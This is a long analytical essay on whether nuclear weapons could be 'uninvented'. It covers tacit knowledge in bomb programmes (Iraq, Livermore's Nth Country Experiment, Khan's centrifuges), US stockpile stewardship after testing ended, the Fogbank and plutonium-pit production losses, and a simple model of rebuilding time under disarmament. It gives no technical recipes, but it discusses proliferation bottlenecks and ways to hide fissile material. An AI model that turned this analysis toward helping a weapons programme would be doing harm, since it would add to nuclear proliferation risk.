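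Iraq's programme shows how far the black-boxing of nuclear weapons had got by 1991. International inspectors examined the programme in unusual detail after the Gulf War and found that it had had nearly every advantage money could buy. It had high priority, a fairly large technical workforce and plenty of computing power. Its staff had searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained relevant computer programs. Firms in at least seven countries had sold it specialised metalworking and measuring equipment, although Western authorities intercepted some orders.

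Iraq had still not built a bomb after about fifteen years. A "lack of skilled personnel" was its weak point, according to one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, and held back both uranium production and weapon design. The Iraqis had drawn up at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on a practical one. The version they were considering looked so unstable that one inspector would not have wanted to be nearby if it "fell off the edge of this desk".

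This is decent evidence that equipment didn't replace skill, but Iraq also faced other difficulties. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply plutonium, so the Iraqis had to turn to uranium, which was harder. They also seem to have wanted a bomb small enough for a missile, whereas the first American bombs only had to fit in a large aircraft. The war ended the attempt before they finished, and experts disagreed about how close they were. Iraq may therefore show only that a programme with bought equipment was slow.

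A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. He argues that if it had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to put a weapon together.

### Other reasons for the delays

All five programmes in the table had to produce their own nuclear material, which usually took far more money and people than designing the bomb. The workforce building the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. A country that took five years to get the bomb may have spent much of that time waiting for plutonium while its designers had little left to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and refuse to estimate how long it takes to design a weapon.

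Livermore didn't have this problem. When it opened in September 1952, it could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, and cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But relations between the two laboratories were poor, and few of Livermore's people had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first left the tower that held the bomb standing, and Los Alamos staff photographed Livermore staff trying to pull it down with a Jeep. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

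Dennis uses Livermore's failures as evidence for the uninvention thesis, which appears to predict them. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying out an unusual material. Its failures show that new designers with good documents can get a new idea wrong. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened if the same people had tried to reproduce a bomb that worked.

Outside the United States, first tests seem always to have succeeded, at least up to 1995. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view, since people who lacked an essential skill ought to have failed more often. The cost of nuclear material probably explains part of this, because governments tested everything else extensively before risking any, which gave teams years of trial and error with the parts before their first explosion. Livermore could take more risks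 because someone else had produced its material. The successful first tests are therefore compatible with a need for skill, but they suggest that teams could acquire it without nuclear tests of their own.

Most later states moved from atomic to thermonuclear weapons faster than the United States, which took seven years. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, but France took eight. Part of the American delay came from serious doubts about whether early hydrogen bomb designs could work, and later states had no such doubts about the basic idea. The pattern also fits the designers' greater confidence in their calculations for the thermonuclear stage.

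### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Livermore tested whether physicists could design a bomb from documents alone. American officials were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. In May 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had any experience with weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden couldn't remember hearing of implosion.

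They succeeded, at least on paper. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) put the total effort at three person-years, spread over about two and a half years. The physicists chose an implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished a simpler gun-type design much sooner. They considered their final design credible without a test. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced Livermore designer who edited the report, eventually told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion (National Security Archive, 2025).

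But two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote in a critique for the report that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Censors have removed most of their reasons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who points out that only the young physicists say in the report that the design would work as expected. The two verdicts may conflict less than they seem to, because a bomb could miss its predicted yield by a wide margin and still destroy a city.

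If Frank was right, the result poses a problem for P1. Three beginners, with no senior designer to learn from, had apparently produced a usable design for a large, basic bomb in less time than it normally took to train a weapons designer. They had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work, and they could read the extensive literature on explosives and reactors published since 1945.

However, the experiment tested only part of the job. The physicists had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, a rule that deliberately excluded manufacturing and procurement, which had given the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. When they wanted an experiment, they wrote a request, and senior Livermore staff sent back an answer, standing in for the support groups a real country would have needed. A new weapons programme would have to find people who could run such experiments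 and recognise a bad result.

Other features of the experiment made things harder for the physicists. They could put technical questions to the laboratory only in writing, a rule meant to prevent hints from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", as the National Security Archive quotes Frank. They complained that this was slow and caused misunderstandings. They also had no wider group of colleagues to argue with about their work. Late in 1965 they thought they could submit a final design in a month or two, but it took them most of another year.

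Frank didn't think that any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment showed that a small, able group could do without secret design documents, but nobody built the bomb or any part of it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the limiting factor was nuclear material and not know-how.

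### Skill, management and centrifuges

Since 1995, scholars have paid more attention to why so many programmes were slow. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans finds that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. He blames management more than missing knowledge. He argues that rulers in developing countries interfere with their scientists and engineers and undermine their professionalism. He contrasts these programmes with China's, whose head, Nie Rongzhen, was a gifted organiser with the freedom to do his work.

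This explanation partly competes with the tacit knowledge one. If Iraq's leaders managed their experts badly, its shortage of skill may have been due as much to poor government as to the difficulty of building bombs. But the two explanations are also compatible, because people learn a craft best in a stable group that can admit its mistakes.

The clearest comparison between copying and starting afresh comes from gas centrifuges, spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Khan stole plans for one from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, and took them to Pakistan. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites an estimate by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete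 its centrifuge design. Countries that developed their own, simpler centrifuges took two years on average.

Montgomery concludes that Khan's plans slowed Pakistan, and later Libya and Iran, by drawing them away from machines they could have managed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Pakistan was building a more complicated machine and internal rivalries hampered its programme. Still, it suggests that reinventing a simple technology may be quicker than copying a sophisticated one.

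In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with a minimum of people and equipment. He thinks access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because countries' general abilities had grown while the technology had not advanced. His evidence covers only uranium production, not bomb design or assembly, but production was historically the more expensive part.

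In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreign experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapon scientists would leave in large numbers for countries such as Libya and North Korea, but this never happened. States mostly acquired general ability by sending their own people abroad to learn, often on civilian projects, and then bringing them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. South Africans learned mostly about peaceful technology abroad, but this knowledge helped them build a weapons programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi lacked historical evidence that skills from civilian nuclear work carry over to weapons work, and this history provides some.

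Carrigan also tells how Iranian engineers lost some centrifuges before they worked out that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. The Iranian physicist Ahmad Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, replied that Carrigan had made this tacit knowledge explicit by publishing it, and that the Iranians had found it out for themselves anyway. Like the short wire in the TEA laser, it was easy to write down once somebody had noticed it. The Iranians probably lost weeks of work, a delay unlikely to stop a programme.

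Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Without it, a programme fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer. He relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi's cases, so his account doesn't independently confirm them, but his modest conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that nobody can copy the bomb.

### Where this leaves P1 and P4

The evidence supports P1, the claim that making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, more strongly for building a bomb than for designing a crude one. The Soviet team had a detailed description of a bomb and Iraq had modern equipment, but both still had to learn how to make parts that worked together. The Nth Country physicists used library books to get a long way with a design, but their experiment did not include building a bomb.

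P4, the claim that nothing else supplies the missing skill, is true of papers and machines, but people from neighbouring fields can supply it. The Soviet Union, France and China were large states that badly wanted the bomb, and they started with physicists and engineers who had never designed one. They had to reinvent much of the work, as the thesis predicts, but they had a bomb in four to nine years, including the time they spent producing the material.

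These states also had advantages that might not survive a long halt. Other countries were testing bombs and building reactors at the time, and some were willing to train foreign students. A state that tried to build a bomb again after two generations without weapons might find fewer people to learn from, unless civilian industry had kept related skills in use.

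## What became of bomb design skill after testing stopped

P3, the claim that unpractised skill dies, was mostly a forecast when MacKenzie and Spinardi made it. Their only precedent was a three-year pause in American testing around 1960. The United States had stopped testing again in 1992, and that halt has now lasted much longer. It is still an imperfect test of the forecast, because the weapons laboratories gave up nuclear explosions but kept working on the weapons. Some of the factories closed altogether, so they are a better place to look for lost skills.

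### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States had carried out 194 nuclear tests by the time it joined a voluntary moratorium in 1958, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012). For the next three years, designers had only their computer codes and non-nuclear experiments. Veterans recalled in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that some people came to think the codes were "absolutely true" during this pause, until a later test exposed their mistake about ageing.

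This story supports P3 less than it first appears to. The veterans described designers who had become worse at doubting their calculations, which is a real loss of judgment. But the mistake itself was about ageing, which the designers may never have known much about, so it may not show that they forgot anything. According to the Los Alamos slides, nobody studied ageing while the country replaced its weapons every ten to fifteen years. The veterans also gave their account thirty years later, while many of their colleagues were arguing against a test ban.

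The laboratories also kept working during the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the start of September 1961. The United States followed about two weeks later and carried out another 860 tests by 1992.

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a longer pause in testing to do more harm. Computers had become far more powerful and could show a simulated explosion as a convincing moving picture, so designers would find the simulation easier to believe. Designers also considered the weapons of around 1961 "forgiving" compared with later ones, although they said they now understood the ageing problem that had surprised them that year.

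### Tests as a school

By the 1980s, nuclear tests were also the main way people at the laboratories learned their jobs. The anthropologist Laura McNamara arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent about six years there. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002) describes the work as a cycle of designing a device, building it, exploding it in Nevada and using the results in the next design. One cycle could take six months to five years. Several cycles overlapped, so there was always another test coming and a newcomer could join at any stage.

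Newcomers took on more responsibility as they gained experience. Senior people used the same tests to show they were still competent. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert complained that weapons design had never had anything like a bar exam or a medical board, because people had relied on test experience to judge competence. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements?

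Hugh Gusterson reached much the same conclusion from fieldwork he began at Livermore in 1987. In his 2015 Institute for Advanced Study essay, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he describes testing as the way apprentices learned and the way the laboratory decided who ranked above whom.

Testing had also never produced much statistical proof that the weapons worked. A complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars, so nobody exploded the same design repeatedly to measure its failure rate. Military planners trusted the weapons largely because they trusted the designers, whose new devices had a long record of going off as intended. When testing ended, the laboratories had to find other ways to train designers and to give outsiders reason to trust them.

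### The bargain of 1993

The last American nuclear test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Congress had just voted for a nine-month moratorium on testing. President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it because, according to Gusterson, its sponsor had attached it to money for a giant particle collider in Texas that Bush wanted before the election.

The law still allowed up to fifteen tests to prepare the arsenal for a permanent ban. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, suspected that those tests might become a way to restart the testing programme. In May 1993 she invited the laboratory directors to Washington to make their case, along with three physicists who favoured a ban, including Ray Kidder, the Livermore dissenter. Gusterson later interviewed ten people who were in the room. Their accounts differ, but all ten said the meeting went badly for the directors.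 On the second afternoon, one of the directors offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as they had received for testing.

The government more or less accepted, and in July Clinton extended the moratorium. The programme that followed is called stockpile stewardship. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, put its expected cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing programme. By 2015, according to Gusterson, it was over $8 billion a year. Victor Reis led the team that designed the programme, so he is partly praising his own work, but the article is still a good guide to what the laboratories do.

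Stewardship has three main parts. Staff inspect weapons from the arsenal for ageing and replace deteriorated parts. They run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, including implosions of substitute metals and "subcritical" experiments, which use too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. They also simulate complete explosions on some of the world's fastest computers and check the simulations against the new experiments and the records of old tests. Every year the laboratories must certify that each type of weapon would still work.

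In 1993 the planners estimated that they had about ten years to build computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, because weapons were ageing and the few people with test experience were approaching retirement. They wanted the new codes ready while those people could still judge whether the results looked right. The laboratories reached the target speed, and by 2016 their computers were many times faster than that.

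Los Alamos still shrank in the early years. McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, reports that it went from roughly 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers, while more than 400 left. A geophysicist remembered people saying that nobody would ever be able to sell a house in the town. If the government had let the decline continue, the United States might have provided a much clearer test of P3.

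### What the laboratories learned without exploding anything

In some areas, most notably the ageing of plutonium, the laboratories came to know more than they had during the testing years. Some experts had expected the metal to swell and weaken as it aged, which would have meant replacing the core of every weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore studied old plutonium from the arsenal and samples made to age faster than normal. They found no such swelling, and in 2006 they estimated that the cores of most weapon types would last 85 years or more. Reis and colleagues add that researchers still lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves during an implosion.

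This is explicit knowledge, and researchers produced it without needing a test-trained designer's feel for the subject. It also covers the kind of question that the laboratories got wrong in 1961. So while the laboratories were losing old skills after 1992, research was replacing some of the judgment that designers had once needed.

Experiments could also still contradict the codes. Livermore's National Ignition Facility is an enormous laser built to make a tiny capsule of fuel undergo fusion. The best codes had suggested that the fuel would ignite, meaning it would give out more energy than the laser put in, and the laboratory's director predicted success by late 2012, but the fuel had not ignited by then. According to a government report that year, the shots were producing less energy than the codes predicted. Reis and colleagues explain that small flaws in the capsule, and even the thin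 membrane holding it, had spoiled the implosion far more than anyone had expected. Livermore finally achieved ignition in December 2022.

The codes were wrong for years about a problem close to weapons physics, as sceptics of simulation had feared. But experiments on the laser exposed the error, and a staff with little or no experience of nuclear tests worked out the cause and eventually fixed it. That work is a fair substitute for some of what a young designer used to learn in Nevada, though it isn't direct evidence that the codes are right about a warhead.

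Kidder was unhappy with stewardship for a different reason. He had wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had passed their tests, which Gusterson says is closer to the approach Russia later adopted. The American laboratories instead refurbished their weapons with updated parts, so the weapons slowly changed, and relied on their own scientists' judgment that the changes were harmless. Kidder's method would need less judgment from designers but more skill in the factories, because exact copies are hard to make, as Miller and colleagues had argued in the 1980s.

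### Learning the lore

Several senior designers at Los Alamos worried that nobody would replace them. In the late 1990s they set up a classified two-year course called TITANS, with lectures, a thesis and an oral examination by experienced designers. The lectures covered the physics, and the speakers also told stories about designs that had failed embarrassingly and others that had worked after colleagues said they wouldn't.

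McNamara sat in on the classes in 1999 and met a young physicist who had joined the laboratory after a doctorate in high-energy physics. He worked closely with two of its most respected designers, who talked to him about the testing days and the role of intuition in writing codes. "There's a lore to doing things," he told her. "I'm learning the lore." He was picking up tacit knowledge in the usual way, by working beside people who had it, even though testing had stopped.

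But he was learning from teachers who had themselves learned from tests. Knowledge passed on this way becomes less reliable if each generation can repeat the stories but fewer people can tell when a story no longer applies. McNamara's fieldwork couldn't settle whether this was happening, because she was observing the first generation while many of the old designers were still around to correct it.

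Some of those old designers worried about what they saw. One told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver who is convinced he has excellent judgment. Sherry Turkle reports in *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* that senior scientists made the same comparison in her own studies of simulation. One Los Alamos designer explained that everyone in the older generation had written a code from scratch, while younger people tended to modify somebody else's, so they were good at using it but knew much less about what was inside.

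Another senior designer, whom Turkle calls Adam Luft, felt confident only when he could get at the underlying program and test one part against another. He distinguished checking that a code solves its equations correctly, which designers can do, from checking that the equations are the right ones. The second is harder, and nuclear tests used to help with it.

Age did not fully explain how weapons scientists felt about simulation. At Livermore, older designers who had been very hostile to simulation warmed to it after the laboratory began to compare weapons design with building a bridge, which engineers don't expect to test beforehand. Some of the sharpest critics of Los Alamos's virtual reality room, where scientists could stand inside a simulated explosion, were young. One said he had been surprised by how little he learned there that he couldn't get from graphs on a screen.

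Gusterson was struck by how completely the laboratories changed their minds. In about ten years, Livermore went from insisting that it couldn't vouch for the weapons without tests to insisting that it could, and its staff came to agree. Both positions warrant a little suspicion, since each suited the laboratory's budget at the time. The reversal also weakens the designers' earlier warnings about how fast judgment would fade, which were among the main evidence for P3.

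From about 2000 the laboratories tried to formalize some of this judgment. For each weapon they now estimate how far it is from failing and how uncertain that estimate is, and they compare the two. Designers have to state what they don't know, which veteran designers had mostly only sensed. One of the young designers from the TITANS course spent an internal sabbatical with the laboratory's statisticians to get better at this.

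Staff numbers don't suggest that the skill is dying out either. In IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In*, Scott, who heads the Los Alamos division that designs and certifies weapons, says the division has 220 people. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about thirty designers at Los Alamos in the late 1980s. The figures aren't comparable, because the 220 include people who do other jobs, but a division of that size can at least train newcomers.

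The people who had measured the explosions fared worse. They had designed the instruments that went down the hole with the bomb, and during the testing years their groups were among the most powerful at Los Alamos. After 1992 recruitment fell sharply. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. An engineer with twenty years of testing experience doubted that his younger colleagues could carry out a test if asked. This is what P3 predicts, and it happened in the specialty that had lost most of its work.

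### Getting it on tape

The laboratories also tried to record what their veterans knew before they left. Los Alamos started an archiving programme in the early 1990s and worked with IBM and Xerox on electronic storage. Livermore began a similar project in 1993, which within a year included other American sites and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Sandia, which engineers the weapons' non-nuclear parts, filmed groups of veterans talking about their old projects and indexed the transcripts so staff could search them.

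Some of the most valuable people were also the hardest to replace with written records. When the celebrated Livermore designer Seymour Sack was preparing to retire in 2005, his colleagues worried that he hadn't written down many important things because his memory was so good. This prompted a drive to videotape him and other scientists who were about to leave.

McNamara doubts that archives can preserve design skill very well, because they keep what people made while working out a design but not the thinking behind it. A drawing or memo from the testing years made sense to the people using it to prepare a particular test, and without those people it may be hard to know what it was for.

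One of her examples suggests a less gloomy conclusion. She spent an afternoon with a retired scientist who was adding notes to data from a test in the 1980s. Many things could affect the quality of such data, and someone who had never worked on a test wouldn't know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said, but he was writing it down as he spoke. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, which people can share if they realise somebody will need it. Much of what the veterans knew may have been like this, although the scientist couldn't anticipate every question a future reader might have.

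Efforts to preserve the old designers' knowledge were patchy. Managers praised the designers' wisdom in public, but none of the three laboratories committed to a full programme, and enthusiasts often had to raise money for their own projects. Most staff cared more about the weapons' current problems than about what somebody might need to know in thirty years. In the late 1990s, a commission set up by Congress criticised the Department of Energy for having no proper plan.

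Secrecy was another obstacle. A good archive collects scattered knowledge and makes it easy to search, so it could help spies as well as trainees. In 1999 an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attacked plans for a network holding nearly all the country's weapon design secrets, and after a series of security scandals at Los Alamos the laboratories never built it. Efforts to keep engineers in practice also met opposition. When Sandia planned to flight-test a guided bomb in 1998, it described the project as an exercise to maintain its engineers' skills. Critics accused it of evading the limits on new weapons, and Sandia scrapped the project.

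### Fogbank

Factories provide stronger evidence for P3 because some of them actually stopped. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The Tennessee plant that made it ended production around 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the plant had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The government built a new facility and then couldn't get it to produce acceptable material. The trouble cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year.

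Los Alamos published its own account the same year. Staff had rebuilt the old process from what records there were, but the product still wasn't right. After a long investigation, they found that modern methods were removing an impurity that had been essential to the original material, though the original workers hadn't known it mattered.

Fogbank is the closest thing to a small, real case of uninvention. The government had to work out how to make a material that the same plant had made only a decade or so before, even though it had surviving warheads, some documents and plenty of money, and no foreign power was keeping secrets from it. The gap was much shorter than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi used as an illustration, which suggests that production skill can be lost much faster.

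Better interviews with the old workers wouldn't have revealed the impurity's role, because the workers didn't know their process depended on it. Physicists had similarly copied a short wire from one laser to the next without knowing why it mattered. The country lost the ability to make Fogbank for some years, but once the staff at Los Alamos found the answer, they understood the material better than before and could write down what they had learned. The next people to make it should therefore have an easier time than the last.

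### Plutonium cores

The United States has taken much longer to regain its ability to make plutonium cores, known as pits. During the Cold War, a factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado could make more than a thousand a year. It stopped in 1989, after federal agents raided it over environmental crimes, and never reopened.

Los Alamos, which had always handled plutonium on a small scale, took over. It produced its first core fit for certification in 2003, and from 2007 it made about thirty for another submarine warhead. Production then lapsed again, and in 2013 the laboratory halted much of the work in its plutonium building over nuclear safety concerns. In October 2024, thirty-five years after Rocky Flats closed, the government announced that Los Alamos had completed the first core in the current programme to pass every inspection for use in the arsenal. It is meant for the W87-1, a new version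 of a land-based missile warhead.

Congress has told the government to be able to make at least 80 cores a year by 2030, with Los Alamos making 30 and a second plant in South Carolina making the rest. Officials have admitted they will miss the date. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the programme had no complete schedule or cost estimate, and identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion of likely spending. By the end of 2025 Los Alamos was still working towards its 30 a year, and the second plant was still under construction, with no prospect of making cores before the 2030s.

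Most of these delays probably have little to do with forgotten skill, so they support P3 less than they seem to. Rocky Flats had been dirty and dangerous, and its successors have to meet much stricter rules in buildings that are either old or unfinished. The government also changed its mind repeatedly about how many cores it wanted and where to make them. Los Alamos made good cores within fifteen years of the closure, but making many of them has been harder. Some of that difficulty is a matter of skill, because a whole workforce, and not just a few specialists, has to learn to produce the same object repeatedly. Nobody has separated this part of the delay from the rest.

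Work on warheads has picked up. In May 2025 the government announced the first finished B61-13, a modified version of an existing bomb, almost a year ahead of schedule. Designers are also working on the W93, a new submarine warhead intended for the 2030s. The Reliable Replacement Warhead, an earlier attempt at a new warhead that the laboratories could certify without testing, received $25 million from Congress for study in 2006 but ended within a few years. The current projects give designers who have never seen a nuclear test work closer to that of the testing era than their predecessors had in the 1990s.

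### Sims's criticism

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, criticised MacKenzie and Spinardi's account for concentrating on designers and their judgment. He argued that the skill needed for nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, and that coordinating the specialists requires another skill, which he called transactional knowledge.

In McNamara's description of a nuclear test, a designer had the idea for the device, but building and firing it was the work of machinists, chemists, electricians, geologists, drillers, crane operators and security staff, sometimes hundreds of people over several years. McNamara thinks no single person ever understood everything about a test. Each specialist knew a part of the job and whose part came next, so a future government could hire a good specialist of every kind and still have to teach them to work together.

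Transactional knowledge helps to explain why the laboratories came through the end of testing better than many of their own staff expected. Sims thinks that under stewardship knowledge changed rather than vanished. Designers and engineers went on solving problems together, with a computer simulation or a laser experiment in place of a hole in the desert, so the habit of working together survived even as particular skills faded. McNamara reaches a similar view. She found the weapons programmes remarkably healthy almost fifteen years after the last test, and put this down mainly to the country's continued commitment to nuclear deterrence, which gave people a reason to join and something to do. (She wrote this in a paper for Sandia, so both of these relatively cheerful accounts come from inside the system.)

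Sims doesn't reject the uninvention thesis, however. He thinks nuclear weapons would be uninvented within a generation or two if the laboratories and plants closed completely. This fits his argument, because a retired machinist may keep a skill for decades, but an organisation's ability to coordinate its members is lost when the organisation closes. That ability would also be about the hardest thing to archive.

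It is unclear how much this would slow anyone down. In four years, the Soviet bomb project built a new organisation out of people who had never made a bomb, along with an entire atomic industry. Transactional knowledge may be easy to lose but also fairly quick to recreate, at least for a state that is in a hurry and doesn't mind what it spends.

According to P3, bomb design skill is lost if design and production stop for long enough. Events since 1992 can't settle whether that is true, because no major nuclear power has met the condition. (South Africa dismantled its handful of bombs around 1990, but it hasn't tried to make another, so nobody knows how much of the skill it has lost.) The United States gave up nuclear explosions and for a long time ordered no new designs, but it kept its laboratories open, spent billions of dollars a year on them and maintained thousands of weapons. Defenders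 of P3 can fairly argue that American work never stopped. The results look more like what the thesis predicts in the areas where work did stop or nearly stopped. Fogbank is the clearest example, followed by the measurement of nuclear explosions.

It is also hard to know how well the designers' judgment has lasted. In the early 1990s a senior figure at Los Alamos imagined inspectors twenty years later noticing that a stored weapon had changed in appearance and calling the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe and would still work. He wondered whether they could rely on the answer. The laboratories now answer such questions every year and say they are confident. Their predecessors were also confident in 1961, and learned they were wrong only through a nuclear test.

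## Rebuilding time: what lost skill would do for disarmament

Losing skill would slow a large industrial country that tried to rebuild nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't stop it permanently. The delay matters because countries that had given up their weapons would have to judge how quickly a rival could rebuild its own, and whether they would find out in time to respond.

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) argues that people who ask who has the bomb really mean to ask how quickly a country could produce one. In 1976, two years after India's first nuclear explosion, he had compared asking whether India had the bomb with asking whether Switzerland has an army. He answered that Switzerland doesn't really have one, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. For nuclear weapons, he thinks the answer should be a schedule of how many a government could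 produce and by when. On this view, disarming only slows a country's schedule.

### The slowest need

Rebuilding time is how long a party that has given up a capability would need to get it back. (Writers on disarmament also call it reconstitution time.) To rebuild a nuclear weapon, a country needs fissile material, plant for making and assembling the parts, and people with the skill to do the work. If the country can work on all of these at once, the slowest one sets the pace. Let *M*, *P* and *S* be the times it needs to obtain material, plant and skilled people. The rebuilding time *R* is then

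*R* = max(*M*, *P*, *S*)

Warning time is the part of the rebuilding time that is left for others to respond once they have detected the attempt. If detection takes a time *D*, the warning time *W* is

*W* = *R* − *D*

Suppose a country needs five years to obtain the material, two to rebuild the plant and three to recover the skill, and works on all three at once. Rebuilding then takes five years, and if other countries notice after two, they have three years' warning. If skill faded until it took four years to recover, neither figure would change, because the material would still take longest.

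The formula is a simplification, because a real programme can't do everything at once. Machinists need a plant to practise in, and designers need experimental results to learn from. Rebuilding therefore probably takes longer than the slowest need would take by itself, and fading skill may add some delay even when another need takes longer to meet.

### Fifty designers

An invented example shows when skill starts to matter. Suppose a country with fifty weapons designers stops all weapons work and recruits nobody. By one estimate, the United States had about that many good designers in the late 1980s. The designers' ages are evenly spread from 30 to 65, and they retire at 65. After *t* years, 50 × (35 − *t*)/35 of them are still of working age, which is about 36 after ten years, about 21 after twenty and none after thirty-five.

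This example assumes the plant takes two years to rebuild, and the designers need one year to recover their skill after a ten-year break and three years after a twenty-year break. The two recovery times are guesses. Once no designers are left, the country has to train new ones, which takes five to ten years according to the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed.

| Years since work stopped | Designers under 65 | Time to recover skill | Rebuilding time if material takes 5 years | Rebuilding time if material takes 6 months |
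|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 1 year | 5 years (material slowest) | 2 years (plant slowest) |
| 20 | 21 | 3 years | 5 years (material slowest) | 3 years (skill slowest) |
| 35 | 0 | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years (skill slowest) | 5 to 10 years (skill slowest) |

If the country has to make its fissile material from scratch, twenty years of fading skill add nothing to its rebuilding time. If it already has material, perhaps from civilian reactors or a secret store, then by year twenty recovering the skill is the slowest part of rebuilding. In that case, other countries that take two years to notice the rebuilding would get no warning if it began in year ten and one year's warning if it began in year twenty.

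Schelling gives a reason to take the second case seriously. He points out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and water at the bottom of a well would hide its radiation. He thinks fear of a whistle-blower is the only thing that might make a government doubt it could hide some plutonium. He also expects "responsible" governments to keep material available for a crisis, because they must assume others are doing the same.

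A real group of designers might shrink faster than this one. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Christopher Ford (2010), a former American special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, cites a late-1990s finding that some 60 percent of the weapon designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. A group of fifty with those ages would fall to about 20 after fifteen years, while the group with evenly spread ages would still have 29.

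The figure of five to ten years for training is also uncertain, and may be too low, because it describes newcomers who had experienced teachers and could learn from nuclear tests. According to Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, the United States averaged six test explosions for each new model, and France reported needing up to 22. In year thirty-five the newcomers would have no tests, and their only experienced teachers would be retirees aged 65 or over.

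But a government that would accept a crude bomb might need much less time. The beginners in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment produced a credible paper design in about two and a half years. If that is typical, learning to design a bomb would never be the slowest step for a country that had to make its own fissile material. The people making the parts would still have a lot to learn.

### Friction and detection

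In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may steady an otherwise unstable situation. If work on nuclear weapons stopped for long enough, they can imagine other countries detecting an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded, given open skies, open borders and capable intelligence agencies. Relearning takes time and people, so it should lengthen rebuilding and give spies and inspectors more to find.

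They think this would apply especially if the country had to produce new fissile material, which is a big condition. Producing material was historically the most visible part of a weapons programme. In the 1940s the American separation plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in one year than the whole of Canada produced during the war, though modern centrifuges need far less. But in the example above, a country that has to produce material is held up by the material for at least twenty years, and its lost skill makes little difference. Lost skill matters sooner to a country with a hidden store of plutonium, and a few dozen people relearning bomb design are much harder to spot than a separation plant. So fading skill adds most to the rebuilding time where detection is hardest, which makes the friction argument somewhat weaker than it looks.

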